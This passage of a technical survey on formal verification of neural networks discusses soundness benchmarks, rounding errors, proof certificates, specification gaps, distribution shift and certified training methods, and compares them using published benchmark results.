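Organisers can catch false proofs more reliably if they know the right answers in advance. The SAT ReLU benchmark, built from logical formulas, provides known answers for a special kind of network, and *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides them for networks that look more like ordinary classifiers.

The benchmark uses networks trained to answer wrongly on certain chosen inputs, while answering correctly and robustly on most others. A standard search for counterexamples should then fail, so the verifier has to attempt a proof. If it reports a proof despite a planted counterexample, it has a bug. The original collection has 26 networks with 206 planted counterexamples, and it exposed bugs in the well-established verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

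The α,β-CROWN team adapted the idea for the competition. In the 2025 version every property was false, according to Kaulen and colleagues, so a tool could avoid all penalties there by never claiming a proof. The 2026 version is less predictable, since five verifiers each proved 14 of its 60 properties. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 and Vibecheck to 39. SuperSimple, which uses only a basic search, found none, so the planted inputs were well hidden from that kind of attack. α,β-CROWN's only error in the whole track occurred on this benchmark, which its own team proposed. A verifier that passes such a test can still have bugs that the planted inputs don't trigger.

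### Rounding outwards

The oldest remedy for rounding errors is to round every lower bound down and every upper bound up. In (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸, the sum 10⁸ + 1 lies between the neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers 10⁸ and 10⁸ + 8, so these become its bounds. Subtracting 10⁸ gives the interval [0, 8], which contains the real answer, 1, and both computed answers.

If the verifier computes (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 instead, every step is exact and the interval is [1, 1]. This correctly bounds the real value but excludes the 0 that a machine gets by adding in the other order. Szász and colleagues prove more generally that if the machine may use any order, then for some inputs there is an order in which outward rounding gives bounds that miss a possible output. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the lowest output, and they suspect that finding the order that does is NP-hard.

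Outward rounding is practically sound on a machine that always adds in the same known order, provided the verifier follows that order and uses the same precision and rounding rules as the machine. The user then has to trust that the verifier's model of the machine is accurate and stays accurate after software updates.

A cruder bound from numerical analysis holds for every order of addition. When a machine adds n 32-bit numbers, rounding changes the total by at most about (n − 1)·2⁻²⁴ times the sum of their absolute values. For 1,000 numbers whose absolute values add up to 10, that is about 0.0006, which is small enough for many proofs to tolerate. For the detector neuron s it is about 24, so a verifier that allowed for it would return "unknown" for g instead of a misleading proof. Allowing for rounding this way loosens the bounds in every layer and causes more false alarms. The bound assumes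 that the machine adds the terms at that precision, which some fast convolution algorithms don't do.

### Proof certificates

Outward rounding doesn't protect against bugs in the verifier. Verifiers are large programs written for speed, and verifying them is usually impractical. Instead, a verifier can output a record of its proof, called a certificate, and a much simpler program, called a proof checker, can check it.

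A counterexample is a certificate, because anyone can run the network on it. A certificate that no counterexample exists has to contain more. For the original network f and the limit 1.5, it could list the two cases and the inequalities to add in each. If x ≥ 0, a violation would require x > 1.5, but every allowed input satisfies x ≤ 1. Adding −x < −1.5 to x ≤ 1 gives 0 < −0.5, which is impossible. The case x < 0 works the same way. The checker has to confirm that the cases cover every input and that each sum is a contradiction, but it doesn't have to find the cases or the inequalities. For a large network, the list can be very long.

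Marabou produces certificates for networks with ReLUs and several similar functions. Its built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle affect the check too. Another checker, written in the functional programming language Imandra, uses exact arithmetic but runs more slowly. The competition doesn't yet require certificates for proofs, though Ladner and colleagues call requiring them a long-term goal.

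With a certificate, the user no longer has to trust the verifier, but still has to trust the checker and the file that describes the network. Exact arithmetic in the checker doesn't close the gap that Szász and colleagues exploited. An exact certificate for g would be valid, because g meets the requirement over the real numbers.

### One definition for running and proving

George and colleagues present TorchLean, a system meant to close the gap between the network that runs and the network in the proof. It works inside Lean, a programming language and proof assistant with a small core program that checks proofs. The developer defines the network once, as a graph of basic operations, and TorchLean uses this graph both to run the network and to compute bounds on its output. It can also import certificates from other verifiers, which it checks against the graph before accepting.

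The definition includes details that often go wrong in conversion, such as layer dimensions and the mask that determines which parts of a text a transformer can use. Lean rejects a network whose layers have incompatible dimensions. George and colleagues also prove that TorchLean's procedure for computing gradients is correct for the graphs it supports if the derivative rule for each basic operation is correct.

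In TorchLean, the same graph can operate on real numbers, 32-bit numbers or intervals. A theorem about the real-number version doesn't automatically apply to the 32-bit version, but both are defined precisely in the same system, which includes a model of rounding to relate them. Users still have to trust Lean's core and the software that turns Lean programs into machine code, and they have to trust that the 32-bit model matches the actual processor.

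Using a graphics processor adds a further assumption, because TorchLean can pass the heavy computation to fast routines written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for its processors. George and colleagues explicitly mark these routines as outside the verified part. A user who needs that speed therefore still relies on unverified code for the sums whose order Szász and colleagues exploited.

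## Is the proved property the one that matters?

Even if the verifier is sound and the verified network is the one that runs, a proof establishes only the property that someone wrote down. Writing down the property was the easy part for the remainder program, but it is often the hardest part for a neural network, because developers turn to training mainly when they have examples of the behavior they want and no rule that defines it.

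Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry discuss this problem in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022). One of their examples is the part of a self-driving car that has to tell pedestrians and vehicles from other objects. To verify it in the usual way, engineers would need a formal definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels. The definition would have to include a child in a costume and a man half hidden by a van, but exclude a life-size poster of a person. A rule precise enough to check the network's answer on every image would itself be a pedestrian detector.

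Some words have several formal definitions that conflict, and Dolcetti and colleagues give fairness as an example. Group fairness requires a classifier to give each answer equally often to different groups, while individual fairness requires similar answers for similar people. A network may be unable to satisfy both, so choosing which one to prove is partly an ethical decision. Properties of generative models are even harder to define because the output is free text or an image. Changing one word can make a harmless answer about medication dangerous, so proving that the output changes very little wouldn't show that the output is safe.

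### What local robustness leaves out

A single pixel means little by itself, so researchers working with images usually settle for local robustness, which needs only a measure of distance between inputs.

Local robustness doesn't require the answer to be right, so a network that answers "cat" for every image is perfectly robust. Developers exclude such cases by counting only images that the network classifies correctly. Even then, a new photograph will almost never be close enough to a test image for the proof to cover it.

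The certified distances are also small compared with everyday changes. Brightening an image by a tenth of the full range changes every colour value by about 25/255, while the vision transformer benchmark allows 1/255. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark covers the movement of a camera in a room. Ladner and colleagues give a hundredth of a millimetre and 0.00025 degrees as example movements. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, but a moving robot would leave the certified range almost at once.

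Local robustness is still the right property against some attackers. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) consider distance-based specifications useful for protecting against malicious changes to an image, but not for changes such as snow or fog, which no simple formula describes.

### From a legal requirement to an input file

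Recent EU legislation requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human when a user asks. Suppose a developer adds a small classifier that detects such questions and triggers a truthful answer. Cordeiro and colleagues describe systems of this kind as an ordinary program s that relies on a learned component. Inside the component, an encoder e turns the sentence into numbers, the network f processes them, and a decoder u turns the result into a yes or no. Proving that the whole program meets its requirement then takes three steps:

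- Network: f has a property N.
- Component: for every network g with property N, the combination u(g(e(·))) has a property C.
- Program: for every component h with property C, the program s(h) has the required property P.

Here P means that the chatbot always discloses when asked, C means that the component recognises every sentence that asks, and N means that the network answers "yes" throughout certain regions of its input space. A network verifier proves only N. The other two steps hold for any suitable network, so the developer could retrain f and repeat only the proof of N.

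It is difficult to get from N to C because the regions would have to contain the encoding of every possible way of asking, and nobody has a complete list. Cordeiro and colleagues call the mismatch between real objects and the vectors that represent them the embedding gap. It appears even when an input is just 0 for "no" or 1 for "yes". Specifications commonly allow every number in between, because handling the two values separately makes verification slower. A verifier may then report a counterexample at 0.97, which stands for neither answer.

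Training can widen the gap because the developer trains f on a loss, and a loss designed to represent N may still encode a slightly different property from the one in the verifier's file. Cordeiro and colleagues cite such discrepancies even for local robustness.

The specification file is hard to check. Competition specifications use a format called VNN-LIB, in which the writer must state the opposite of the property and give each input number its own bounds, so a one-line definition of robustness for a small image becomes a couple of thousand lines. When the format lacks an operation, benchmark writers may put it in the network. In one benchmark, a network predicts how to run a power grid. The format had no sines or cosines, so the developers added layers to the network that calculate how far each prediction violates the physical constraints. A mistake in those layers would change the property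 being checked without changing the specification file.

Specification tools have improved. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, has a formal grammar and supports non-linear operations and multiple networks, and every benchmark in the competition's regular track now has a VNN-LIB 2.0 version. Vehicle, a higher-level language, lets developers include the encoder and decoder in the specification and use a proof assistant to extend the proof to the whole program. These tools reduce transcription errors, but the developer still has to define which sentences count as asking.

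### A generative network inside the specification

Wu and colleagues let a second network describe the change that a classifier should withstand. They train a generator G on pairs of original and changed images. It takes an image x and a short list of numbers, called a code, and produces a changed version of x. Two further networks calculate the average code μ(x) and its spread σ(x) for that image. The set of changed images is then

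S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ }.

The property is that the classifier classifies every image in S(x) correctly. Feeding the generator's output into the classifier gives one large network with input z, so a verifier only has to check that the answer is correct whenever ‖z‖ ≤ δ.

The generators end in a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that most verifiers of the time handled poorly. Wu and colleagues enclose it between straight lines and look for a violation. If they find one that doesn't occur in the real network, they tighten the bounds near that point and try again. They tested the method on 100 correctly classified images for each kind of change, with a limit of 20 minutes per image. The table gives the number certified.

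| Change | Images | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | digits | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Shear (slanting) | digits | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Rotation | digits | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Fog | small photographs | 84 | 64 | 11 |

If a verifier fails to certify an image, there may be a real counterexample, or the verifier may have run out of time. The competition's distribution-shift benchmark uses the shear generator. In 2026, six verifiers solved all 72 of its instances, proving 64 and refuting 8.

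Each of the 64 proofs shows that the classifier is right on every image that this generator can make from a particular digit with a code in the stated range. It is harder to conclude anything about digits that a person has slanted. Wu and colleagues rely on earlier theory showing that, under favourable training conditions, a real changed image is very likely to be close to some generated one, but the proof covers only the generated images, not others close to them. The number δ is also hard to interpret because it is multiplied by a learned spread that differs between images and between generators, so nobody can convert δ = 0.1 into an angle without looking at the pictures.

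A poor generator can even make the proofs easier. If G returned x unchanged for every code, every correctly classified image would pass. A failed proof is more informative than a successful one because it comes with a counterexample, an image that a person can inspect to decide whether the classifier or the generator is at fault. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still lists the quality of the generator as a limitation and proposes that people check the changes the generator has learned.

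Proofs of this kind can still reveal differences between classifiers that testing misses. Wu and colleagues compared two classifiers with almost the same accuracy on generated slanted digits, 78.7 and 79.5 percent. At δ = 0.1, they certified 37.0 percent of the tested images for one and 73.8 percent for the other.

### Proofs about boxes of sentences

safeNLP attempts the chatbot problem directly, along with the related task of recognising medical questions. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, describe the method. They take a sentence such as "Are you a robot?" and generate variants by adding typing errors, dropping or reordering words and asking a language model to rephrase it. Sentence-BERT, a network that encodes sentences, turns each variant into a point, which in this benchmark has 30 coordinates. They draw the smallest box around the points and ask a verifier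 to prove that the classifier answers "positive" everywhere in the box.

All 1,080 properties in the competition require a positive answer, so a classifier that always answers "positive" would satisfy every one. Ordinary accuracy tests are still needed to rule out such a classifier.

Each proof covers the variants used to build its box, but the developer could have checked those by running the classifier on them. The proof adds something only if new sentences with the same meaning also fall inside the box. Casadio and colleagues measured this by generating more variants automatically. The table shows results for networks without special robustness training, verified with a tool called ERAN.

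| Task | Box around each sentence | Boxes proved | New variants inside some box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot questions | 0.005 in every direction | 88.67% | 1.95% |
| Robot questions | 0.05 in every direction | 0% | 38.47% |
| Robot questions | Enclosing word-level variants | 1.80% | 47.67% |
| Medical questions | 0.005 in every direction | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Medical questions | 0.05 in every direction | 5.00% | 28.49% |
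| Medical questions | Enclosing rephrasings | 50.09% | 28.74% |

Small boxes are easy to prove but contain almost no new variants. For medical questions, the smallest boxes contained 10 of 11,209. Boxes that follow the variants are easier to prove than cubes of 0.05 and contain more new variants. The complete verifier Marabou proved more of them, 11.69 percent for robot questions and 61.57 percent for medical ones.

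The table doesn't show what share of new questions fall inside a *proved* box, which is the number a user would want. Its last column also counts sentences in boxes that the verifier could not prove. The new variants come from the same kinds of automatic edits as the boxes, so questions from real users may well fall inside a box less often.

Some sentences inside a box may not belong there. When Casadio and colleagues asked a language model to rephrase a question about whether the user was chatting to a human, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer about the chatbot's identity. If that sentence's encoding falls inside a proved box, the proof guarantees that the classifier will misclassify it.

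Counterexamples are also ambiguous, because most points in a box don't correspond to any sentence and there is no general way to turn a point back into text. Refuting 662 properties, as verifiers did in 2026, therefore doesn't show that 662 questions fool the classifier. The proofs don't cover the encoder either, so if the developer replaces Sentence-BERT with a newer model, the same sentence gets different coordinates and may land outside its box.

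### When the inputs change

A specification usually constrains a network's output only for inputs in an assumed set D_in, so it is trivially true for any other input. A distribution shift can therefore leave a proof valid but useless. If a car's vision network is verified only for dry roads, the proof guarantees nothing in snow, and an accident there wouldn't refute it.

If the inputs stay inside D_in and only their frequencies change, the proof still holds for all of them, but percentages such as certified accuracy can change. Suppose a developer can certify 90 percent of daytime images and 10 percent of night-time images. If nine in ten images are from daytime, certified accuracy is 82 percent. If half are, it falls to 50 percent.

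A network can also cause the shift. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call this performative prediction in a 2020 paper of that name. They write D(θ) for the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. For example, suppose a bank approves loans for applicants whose score exceeds a threshold θ, and applicants respond by improving their scores until the average is 1 + 0.5θ. The bank then resets θ to the new average and repeats. Starting from θ = 1, the average moves to 1.5, then 1.75, then 1.875, and approaches 2. If a proof about the bank's software covers only scores up to 1.8, the average score exceeds that limit after the third deployment.

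Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to the model. In the example, a response of 0.5 is weak enough, while a response of 1 would make the threshold rise forever. But the process may still settle outside the range that the proof covers, as it does in the example. Freezing the network stops the retraining, but spammers can still keep rewriting a message until the fixed filter lets it through.

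Proofs about controllers already include such feedback through a model of the machine being controlled, but nobody has a comparable model of loan applicants or spammers. ARCH-COMP, another annual competition, has a category for such proofs about controllers.

### Specifying the whole system

Seshia and colleagues recommend starting from a requirement on the whole system and working out what each component must contribute. Engineers can write the result as a contract, which states what a component may assume and what it must then guarantee.

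A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 20²/(2·8) = 25 metres to stop, plus 10 metres if the system takes half a second to react. If the vision network is guaranteed never to overestimate the distance to an obstacle by more than 3 metres, a controller that triggers braking when the reported distance falls to 38 metres will stop the car in time, because the true distance is still at least 35 metres.

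The engineers no longer need to define a pedestrian, since the car should stop for any solid obstacle. The contract also separates harmful errors, such as overestimating the distance by 10 metres, from harmless ones, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist. But to show that the network satisfies its part of the contract, someone still has to know which images contain an obstacle 35 metres away. A simulator or a generator can supply such images, but again they may not match real ones.

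Dolcetti and colleagues complain that few verification methods cover the entire system, including data processing. They add that a system is safe only if all its components and their interactions are safe. One missing contract can therefore leave the requirement on the whole system unproved.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A monitor is a program that checks whether the assumptions of a proof still hold while the system runs. If they don't, the system can switch to a simpler fallback, such as braking or asking a person. Seshia and colleagues argue that designers should look for assumptions that a system can monitor.

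A monitor can easily check whether the proof covers an input to ACAS Xu, because it only has to compare five numbers with their permitted ranges, although it can't detect a faulty sensor that reports a plausible value. For local robustness around test images, a monitor would reject almost every real photograph. For the shear benchmark, it would have to determine which original digit and which code could have produced the image.

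A chatbot could easily check whether a sentence lies in one of safeNLP's proved boxes, but the check would add little. The classifier already answers "positive" to every sentence in those boxes, and the developer would still have to decide what to do with the rest.

Other monitors compare the statistics of recent inputs with those of the training data, but they react slowly to small changes. If a rare kind of input rises from 1 to 2 percent of the total, a sample of 100 inputs will contain about two instead of one, which could easily be chance. It takes roughly 1,000 inputs to be fairly sure that the rate has changed, and the network has processed all of them by then.

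### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction requires labelled examples and a score for how badly a label fits an input, but not a description of the allowed inputs. Suppose a developer calculates the score of the correct label for 99 examples that weren't used in training, and calls the 90th smallest score q. For each new input, the system outputs every label whose score is at most q. This set contains the correct label with at least 90 percent probability, however bad the network is, though a bad network will produce large sets.

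The guarantee assumes that the 99 examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the lowest 90. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If every input in deployment is harder than the calibration examples, the correct label could be missing from every prediction set.

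The 90 percent is also an average. The sets could contain the correct label for 95 percent of daytime images and 45 percent of night-time ones, which averages 90 percent if nine in ten images are taken during the day. With equal numbers of each, the average drops to 70 percent.

Gibbs and Candès (2021) drop the exchangeability assumption in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Their method makes the prediction sets larger after a miss and slightly smaller after a success. Over time, the share of misses approaches the chosen target for any sequence of inputs, including one that reacts to the model. But the system has to learn the correct answer after each prediction, and the guarantee allows many misses in a row when conditions change suddenly, such as on the first day of snow.

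## What happens when training is made to satisfy the verifier?

Ordinary training leaves the specification out of the loss, so a single gradient step could take the small network's a from 1 to 1.8 and break the limit of 1.5. To include the specification, certified training computes a verifier's bound on the worst output over a set of inputs for each training example, and uses that bound in the loss instead of the ordinary output. Lowering the loss then brings the network closer to passing the verifier.

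### A bound in place of the output

After that step, the small network has a = 1.8 and b = 1. Interval bound propagation gives an upper bound of a + b = 2.8 on the output. If the penalty is the amount by which this bound exceeds 1.5, its derivative with respect to each weight is 1, so with step size 0.1 every step lowers both weights by 0.1.

| Steps | a | b | True maximum | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
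| 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.4 |

The requirement holds after three steps, but the penalty doesn't reach zero until the seventh. The true maximum is the larger of the two weights, so only a caused the violation. The penalty also lowers b because interval arithmetic treats both ReLUs as if they could output 1 at once. The network now outputs 0.3 at x = −1, which is too low if the training target there is 1. Every pair of weights between 0 and 1.5 meets the requirement, but interval arithmetic can prove this only for the half of pairs whose sum is at most 1.5.

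The linear relaxation does better on this network. Its bound is a(x + 1)/2 + b(1 − x)/2, whose maximum is the larger of a and b. A penalty on this bound would lower only a and stop after three steps, with b still at 1.

A classifier scores each class and outputs the one with the highest score. Certified training takes the lower bound on the correct class's score and the upper bounds on all the others, and computes the usual loss from these worst-case scores. With two classes, that loss is ln(1 + e^(w − c)), where c is the correct class's score and w is the wrong one's. Scores of c = 2 and w = 1 give a loss of 0.31. If the bounds allow each score to move by 0.8, the worst case is c = 1.2 and w = 1.8, and the loss rises to 1.04. Once the lower bound on the correct class's score is above the upper bounds on all the others, the bounds prove local robustness for that training image.

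Adversarial training, an older approach, searches the input set for an input that gives a high loss and trains on it. The search may miss the worst input, so the loss it finds can be lower than the true worst-case loss, whereas the certified loss is always at least as high as the true worst-case loss. Networks trained adversarially tend to resist known attacks, but verifiers can rarely certify them.

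Certified training is hard to start because the bounds on an untrained network are very loose. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes how the first interval-based method gradually enlarged the input sets over hundreds of passes through the data. The method also began with the ordinary loss and shifted to the certified one during training.

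### The paradox of certified training

Researchers repeatedly found that tighter bounds trained worse networks, contrary to what the small network suggests. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same convolutional network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with five kinds of bound. They then certified each network with the kind of bound used to train it. The property allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

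| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified | Continuous | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

Training with the loosest bound produced the most certifiable network, and training with the tightest came within half a point of the worst result. The tightness score, measured on an ordinarily trained network, is the area under the curve that plots the share of images a bound can certify against the size of the allowed change. CROWN is the linear method that α,β-CROWN builds on. hBox uses intervals at ReLUs whose input can have either sign and exact formulas elsewhere. CROWN-IBP (R) uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output.

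The pattern held on three other image collections, except on one network for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), where CROWN-IBP (R) reached 41.1 percent and intervals reached 40.4 percent.

Jovanović and colleagues prove that tightness itself can't be the problem, because a perfect optimizer would never get a worse result by switching to a strictly tighter bound. On any network, a strictly tighter bound certifies every example that the looser one certifies. This includes the network that gives the looser bound its best possible result, so the tighter bound's own best result is at least as good.

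Among the bounds in the table, the theorem applies to hBox, which is strictly tighter than intervals but still gave a worse network. Better parameters therefore exist for hBox than the ones training found. The theorem doesn't cover the most striking comparison, between CROWN and intervals, because CROWN is tighter on most networks but not provably on all.

### Why tight bounds are hard to train on

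Jovanović and colleagues blame two features of the loss, which the last two columns of the table record. One is discontinuity. CROWN needs a straight line below each ReLU, and it chooses slope 0 if the neuron's input range extends at least as far below zero as above it, and slope 1 otherwise. A tiny change in a weight can switch the choice. Consider

y = max(0, x + w) + 1, for x in [−1, 1],

with w between −1 and 1. The true minimum is always 1, at x = −1. If w is at most 0, CROWN uses slope 0 and finds a lower bound of 1, which is exact. If w is above 0, it uses slope 1 and the bound is w. Raising w from −0.05 to 0.05 therefore drops the bound from 1 to 0.05, although nothing has happened to the true minimum. The gradient gives no warning of the drop, because the bound is flat to the left of zero. hBox has similar jumps where a ReLU's range stops crossing zero and the method switches to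 an exact formula.

The other feature is sensitivity to the weights. The line that CROWN and DeepZ draw above a ReLU has slope u/(u − l), and the weights affect both the top and the bottom of that fraction. The next layer adds up many such fractions and forms new ones from the result. If the first layer's weights move a distance δ in a fixed direction, an interval bound changes along straight pieces. For CROWN and DeepZ, the bound is a ratio of polynomials in δ whose degree can be as high as

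2 · 3ᴮ · Mᴮ⁺¹,

where M is the number of neurons per layer and B is one less than the number of ReLU layers. With two ReLU layers of 100 neurons, that is 60,000. This is an upper limit and the real curve may be much tamer, but a function of this kind can have many dips where gradient descent gets stuck.

Every bound in the table except intervals has at least one of these defects. But the five bounds differ in several ways at once, so comparing them gives only weak evidence. A further experiment by Jovanović and colleagues gives stronger evidence. They took plain intervals and deliberately widened them before each ReLU. One version widened them by a constant amount, which keeps the loss continuous. The others widened them by an amount that jumps as the weights change but never exceeds the constant. With the widening set to 1, the continuous version certified 80.0 percent of the digits, while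 the version with the most jumps averaged 57.0 percent despite having tighter bounds. With the widening set to 2, the figures were 73.4 and 11.3 percent, and a network can score about 11.3 by giving every image the same answer. A version with only a few jumps did slightly better than the continuous one, so tighter bounds can be worth a little discontinuity.

The tight bounds were difficult to repair. Holding CROWN's lower slope at 1, for example, removes the jumps caused by switching the slope but introduces new ones where a ReLU turns off. None of the modified bounds that were tested outperformed interval bounds.

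### Smoothing the loss

If the shape of the loss is the problem, smoothing it should let tight bounds win. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, tested this by replacing the loss at parameters θ with its average over nearby parameters:

L_σ(θ) = E[L(θ + σz)],

where z is standard normal noise. They prove that the averaged loss is continuous and can be differentiated any number of times, as long as the original doesn't grow too fast. In the example with the jump at w = 0, σ = 0.1 gives an average bound of about 0.54 there. The average falls steeply as w increases, so the gradient now does warn of the drop.

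Nobody can compute this average exactly for a real network, so Balauca and colleagues estimate its gradient from random samples. PGPE uses only loss values, while RGS also uses the loss gradients and can be up to 40 times faster. The table gives certified accuracy in their main comparison. DeepPoly is mathematically the same bound as CROWN.

| Bound | Ordinary gradients | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
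| Intervals | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

Interval training does best with ordinary gradients, but DeepPoly does best with smoothing. Smoothing made the interval results worse, which fits the explanation, since the interval loss has no jumps to remove and the sampling only adds noise. DeepPoly with RGS beats ordinary interval training by only 0.65 points, and it needs many more evaluations of a bound that already takes a lot of computation. The result also depends on σ: in one test, 10⁻⁶ left a bad dip in the loss, 5·10⁻⁵ removed it, and 5·10⁻⁴ flattened the loss almost completely. Smoothing reduces both discontinuity and sensitivity, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

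### What intervals can prove about any network

Training with interval bounds works well, but the bounds are loose, so it matters whether any network exists that they can analyse precisely. Two theorems appear to conflict on this.

Baader and colleagues proved in 2020 that networks certified with intervals can approximate any continuous function to any precision. But *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proved that no ReLU network of any size can be "completely" provable with intervals, even for three points on a line.

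The three points are −2, 0 and 2, and the network's output should be negative, positive and negative. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so the largest regions that don't overlap have radius 1. A completely provable network is one for which intervals prove the right sign around each point for *every* radius below 1. The network 1 − |x|, built as

1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x),

has the right sign on all these regions. Around 0 with radius r, however, each ReLU lies between 0 and r, so the interval lower bound is 1 − 2r. That proves a positive sign only for radii below ½.

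A different network can do better. Let p(x) be a ramp that is 0 up to x = −1, climbs to 1 at x = −0.9 and stays there. It takes two ReLUs, one after the other:

p(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − max(0, 10(x + 1))).

Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds for p because x appears only once in the formula. For p(x) + p(−x) − 1.5, it also proves the output everywhere within 0.9 of each of the three points. Around the point 0, both ramps equal 1, so the output is 0.5. Around each of the other two points, one ramp is 0 and the other is 1, so the output is −0.5.

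A steeper ramp does the same for radius 0.99, or for any other radius chosen in advance, but no single network works for all of them. A completely provable network must be positive between −1 and 1 and negative just outside, so it is exactly 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a network has the same output at two inputs, intervals can't rule out that output on some slightly smaller box between them. Here, the interval bound still includes 0 on some box strictly inside (−1, 1), so intervals fail to prove that the network is positive there.

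The two theorems are compatible because Baader and colleagues fix the precision before building a network, whereas Mirman and colleagues require one network to be provable right up to the point where the regions touch.

Interval provability also depends on depth. Mirman and colleagues consider points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels. They prove that no network with a single hidden layer is interval-provable at radius α on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more such points, which means nine or more at radius ½. A single hidden layer is enough to classify the same points robustly, so the limit comes from the method of proof. The ramp network avoids it by using two hidden layers.

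The three-point theorem only weakly supports Mirman and colleagues' suggestion that their results explain the gap between certified and ordinary accuracy on photographs. Benchmarks fix one small radius, and if images from different classes are further apart than twice that radius, the theorem does not rule out a network that intervals can certify on all the training images. Such a network might be enormous, gradient descent might never find it, and it might do badly on new images. Those problems are more likely to explain the gap than a proof that no such network exists.

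### The cost in accuracy

Most recent methods accept a less direct route. They train on a mixture of the adversarial loss and the interval loss,

(1 − α)·(loss on the attacked input) + α·(loss from the interval bound),

and leave the proof to a complete verifier afterwards. This particular mixture is called MTL-IBP. On the small network, an attack would find x = 1 and lower only a. With α = 0.1 and step size 0.1, a reaches 1.5 after three steps while b falls only to 0.97. The interval bound is then 2.47 and proves nothing, but splitting the problem into x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0 proves the requirement at once. The mixture is no longer a guaranteed bound on the worst-case loss. That does no harm to the final guarantee, which comes entirely from the verifier that runs after training.

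CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, is the usual test. Ladner and colleagues list 57.19 percent standard accuracy for CNN-7, a standard seven-layer network, and 35.49 percent certified accuracy when each colour value may change by up to 8/255. Ordinary networks already exceeded 95 percent standard accuracy on these photographs in 2021. In the competition's certified-training benchmark, 2,994 of 60,000 checks timed out, so certified accuracy slightly understates what a verifier with unlimited time might prove.

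Two studies try to recover some of the lost accuracy through distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. In both, the teacher is adversarially trained and has the same design as the student. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses a method called CC-Dist, in which the student imitates the values in the teacher's last hidden layer. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses AD-CERT, which matches the student's class probabilities on attacked images to the teacher's on the original images. Both methods keep an interval term in the loss.

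De Palma's comparison of teacher and student shows most clearly how much accuracy is lost in exchange for provable robustness. At 8/255, the teacher had 78.16 percent standard accuracy and 41.62 percent accuracy under a strong battery of attacks. The verifier certified none of the first 500 test images, with up to 600 seconds for each. Some of the teacher's answers may well be robust, but the verifier couldn't prove it. The student had 55.13 percent standard accuracy and 36.80 percent under attack, and the verifier certified 35.8 percent of the same 500 images. The student's accuracy was therefore about 23 points lower on the standard measure and 5 points lower under attack, but its certified accuracy was within about a point of its accuracy under attack, so almost all its remaining robustness is provable.

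The next table, from Melis and colleagues, gives standard accuracy followed by certified accuracy. TinyImageNet has 200 classes.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals alone | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
| CC-Dist | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
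| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

For small changes to the input, the newer methods considerably improve both standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255, however, they improve only standard accuracy, and all four methods for ReLU networks certify between 35 and 36 percent. Differences that small are hard to distinguish from chance, since De Palma's 95 percent confidence interval for CC-Dist, over six repetitions, is 35.05 ± 0.50. SortNet, which isn't a ReLU network, certifies 40.39 percent. Its design guarantees that its outputs never change faster than its inputs, which limits the effect of any small change. De Palma takes SortNet's lead as a sign that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255.

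### How much of the progress is tuning

Certified training has many settings that developers choose in advance, such as the weight α and the number of passes over which the input sets grow. Results can depend on these settings as much as on the method. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-Dist with AD-CERT's settings and teacher, it reached 59.80 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, compared with 64.60 percent for De Palma's own version. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

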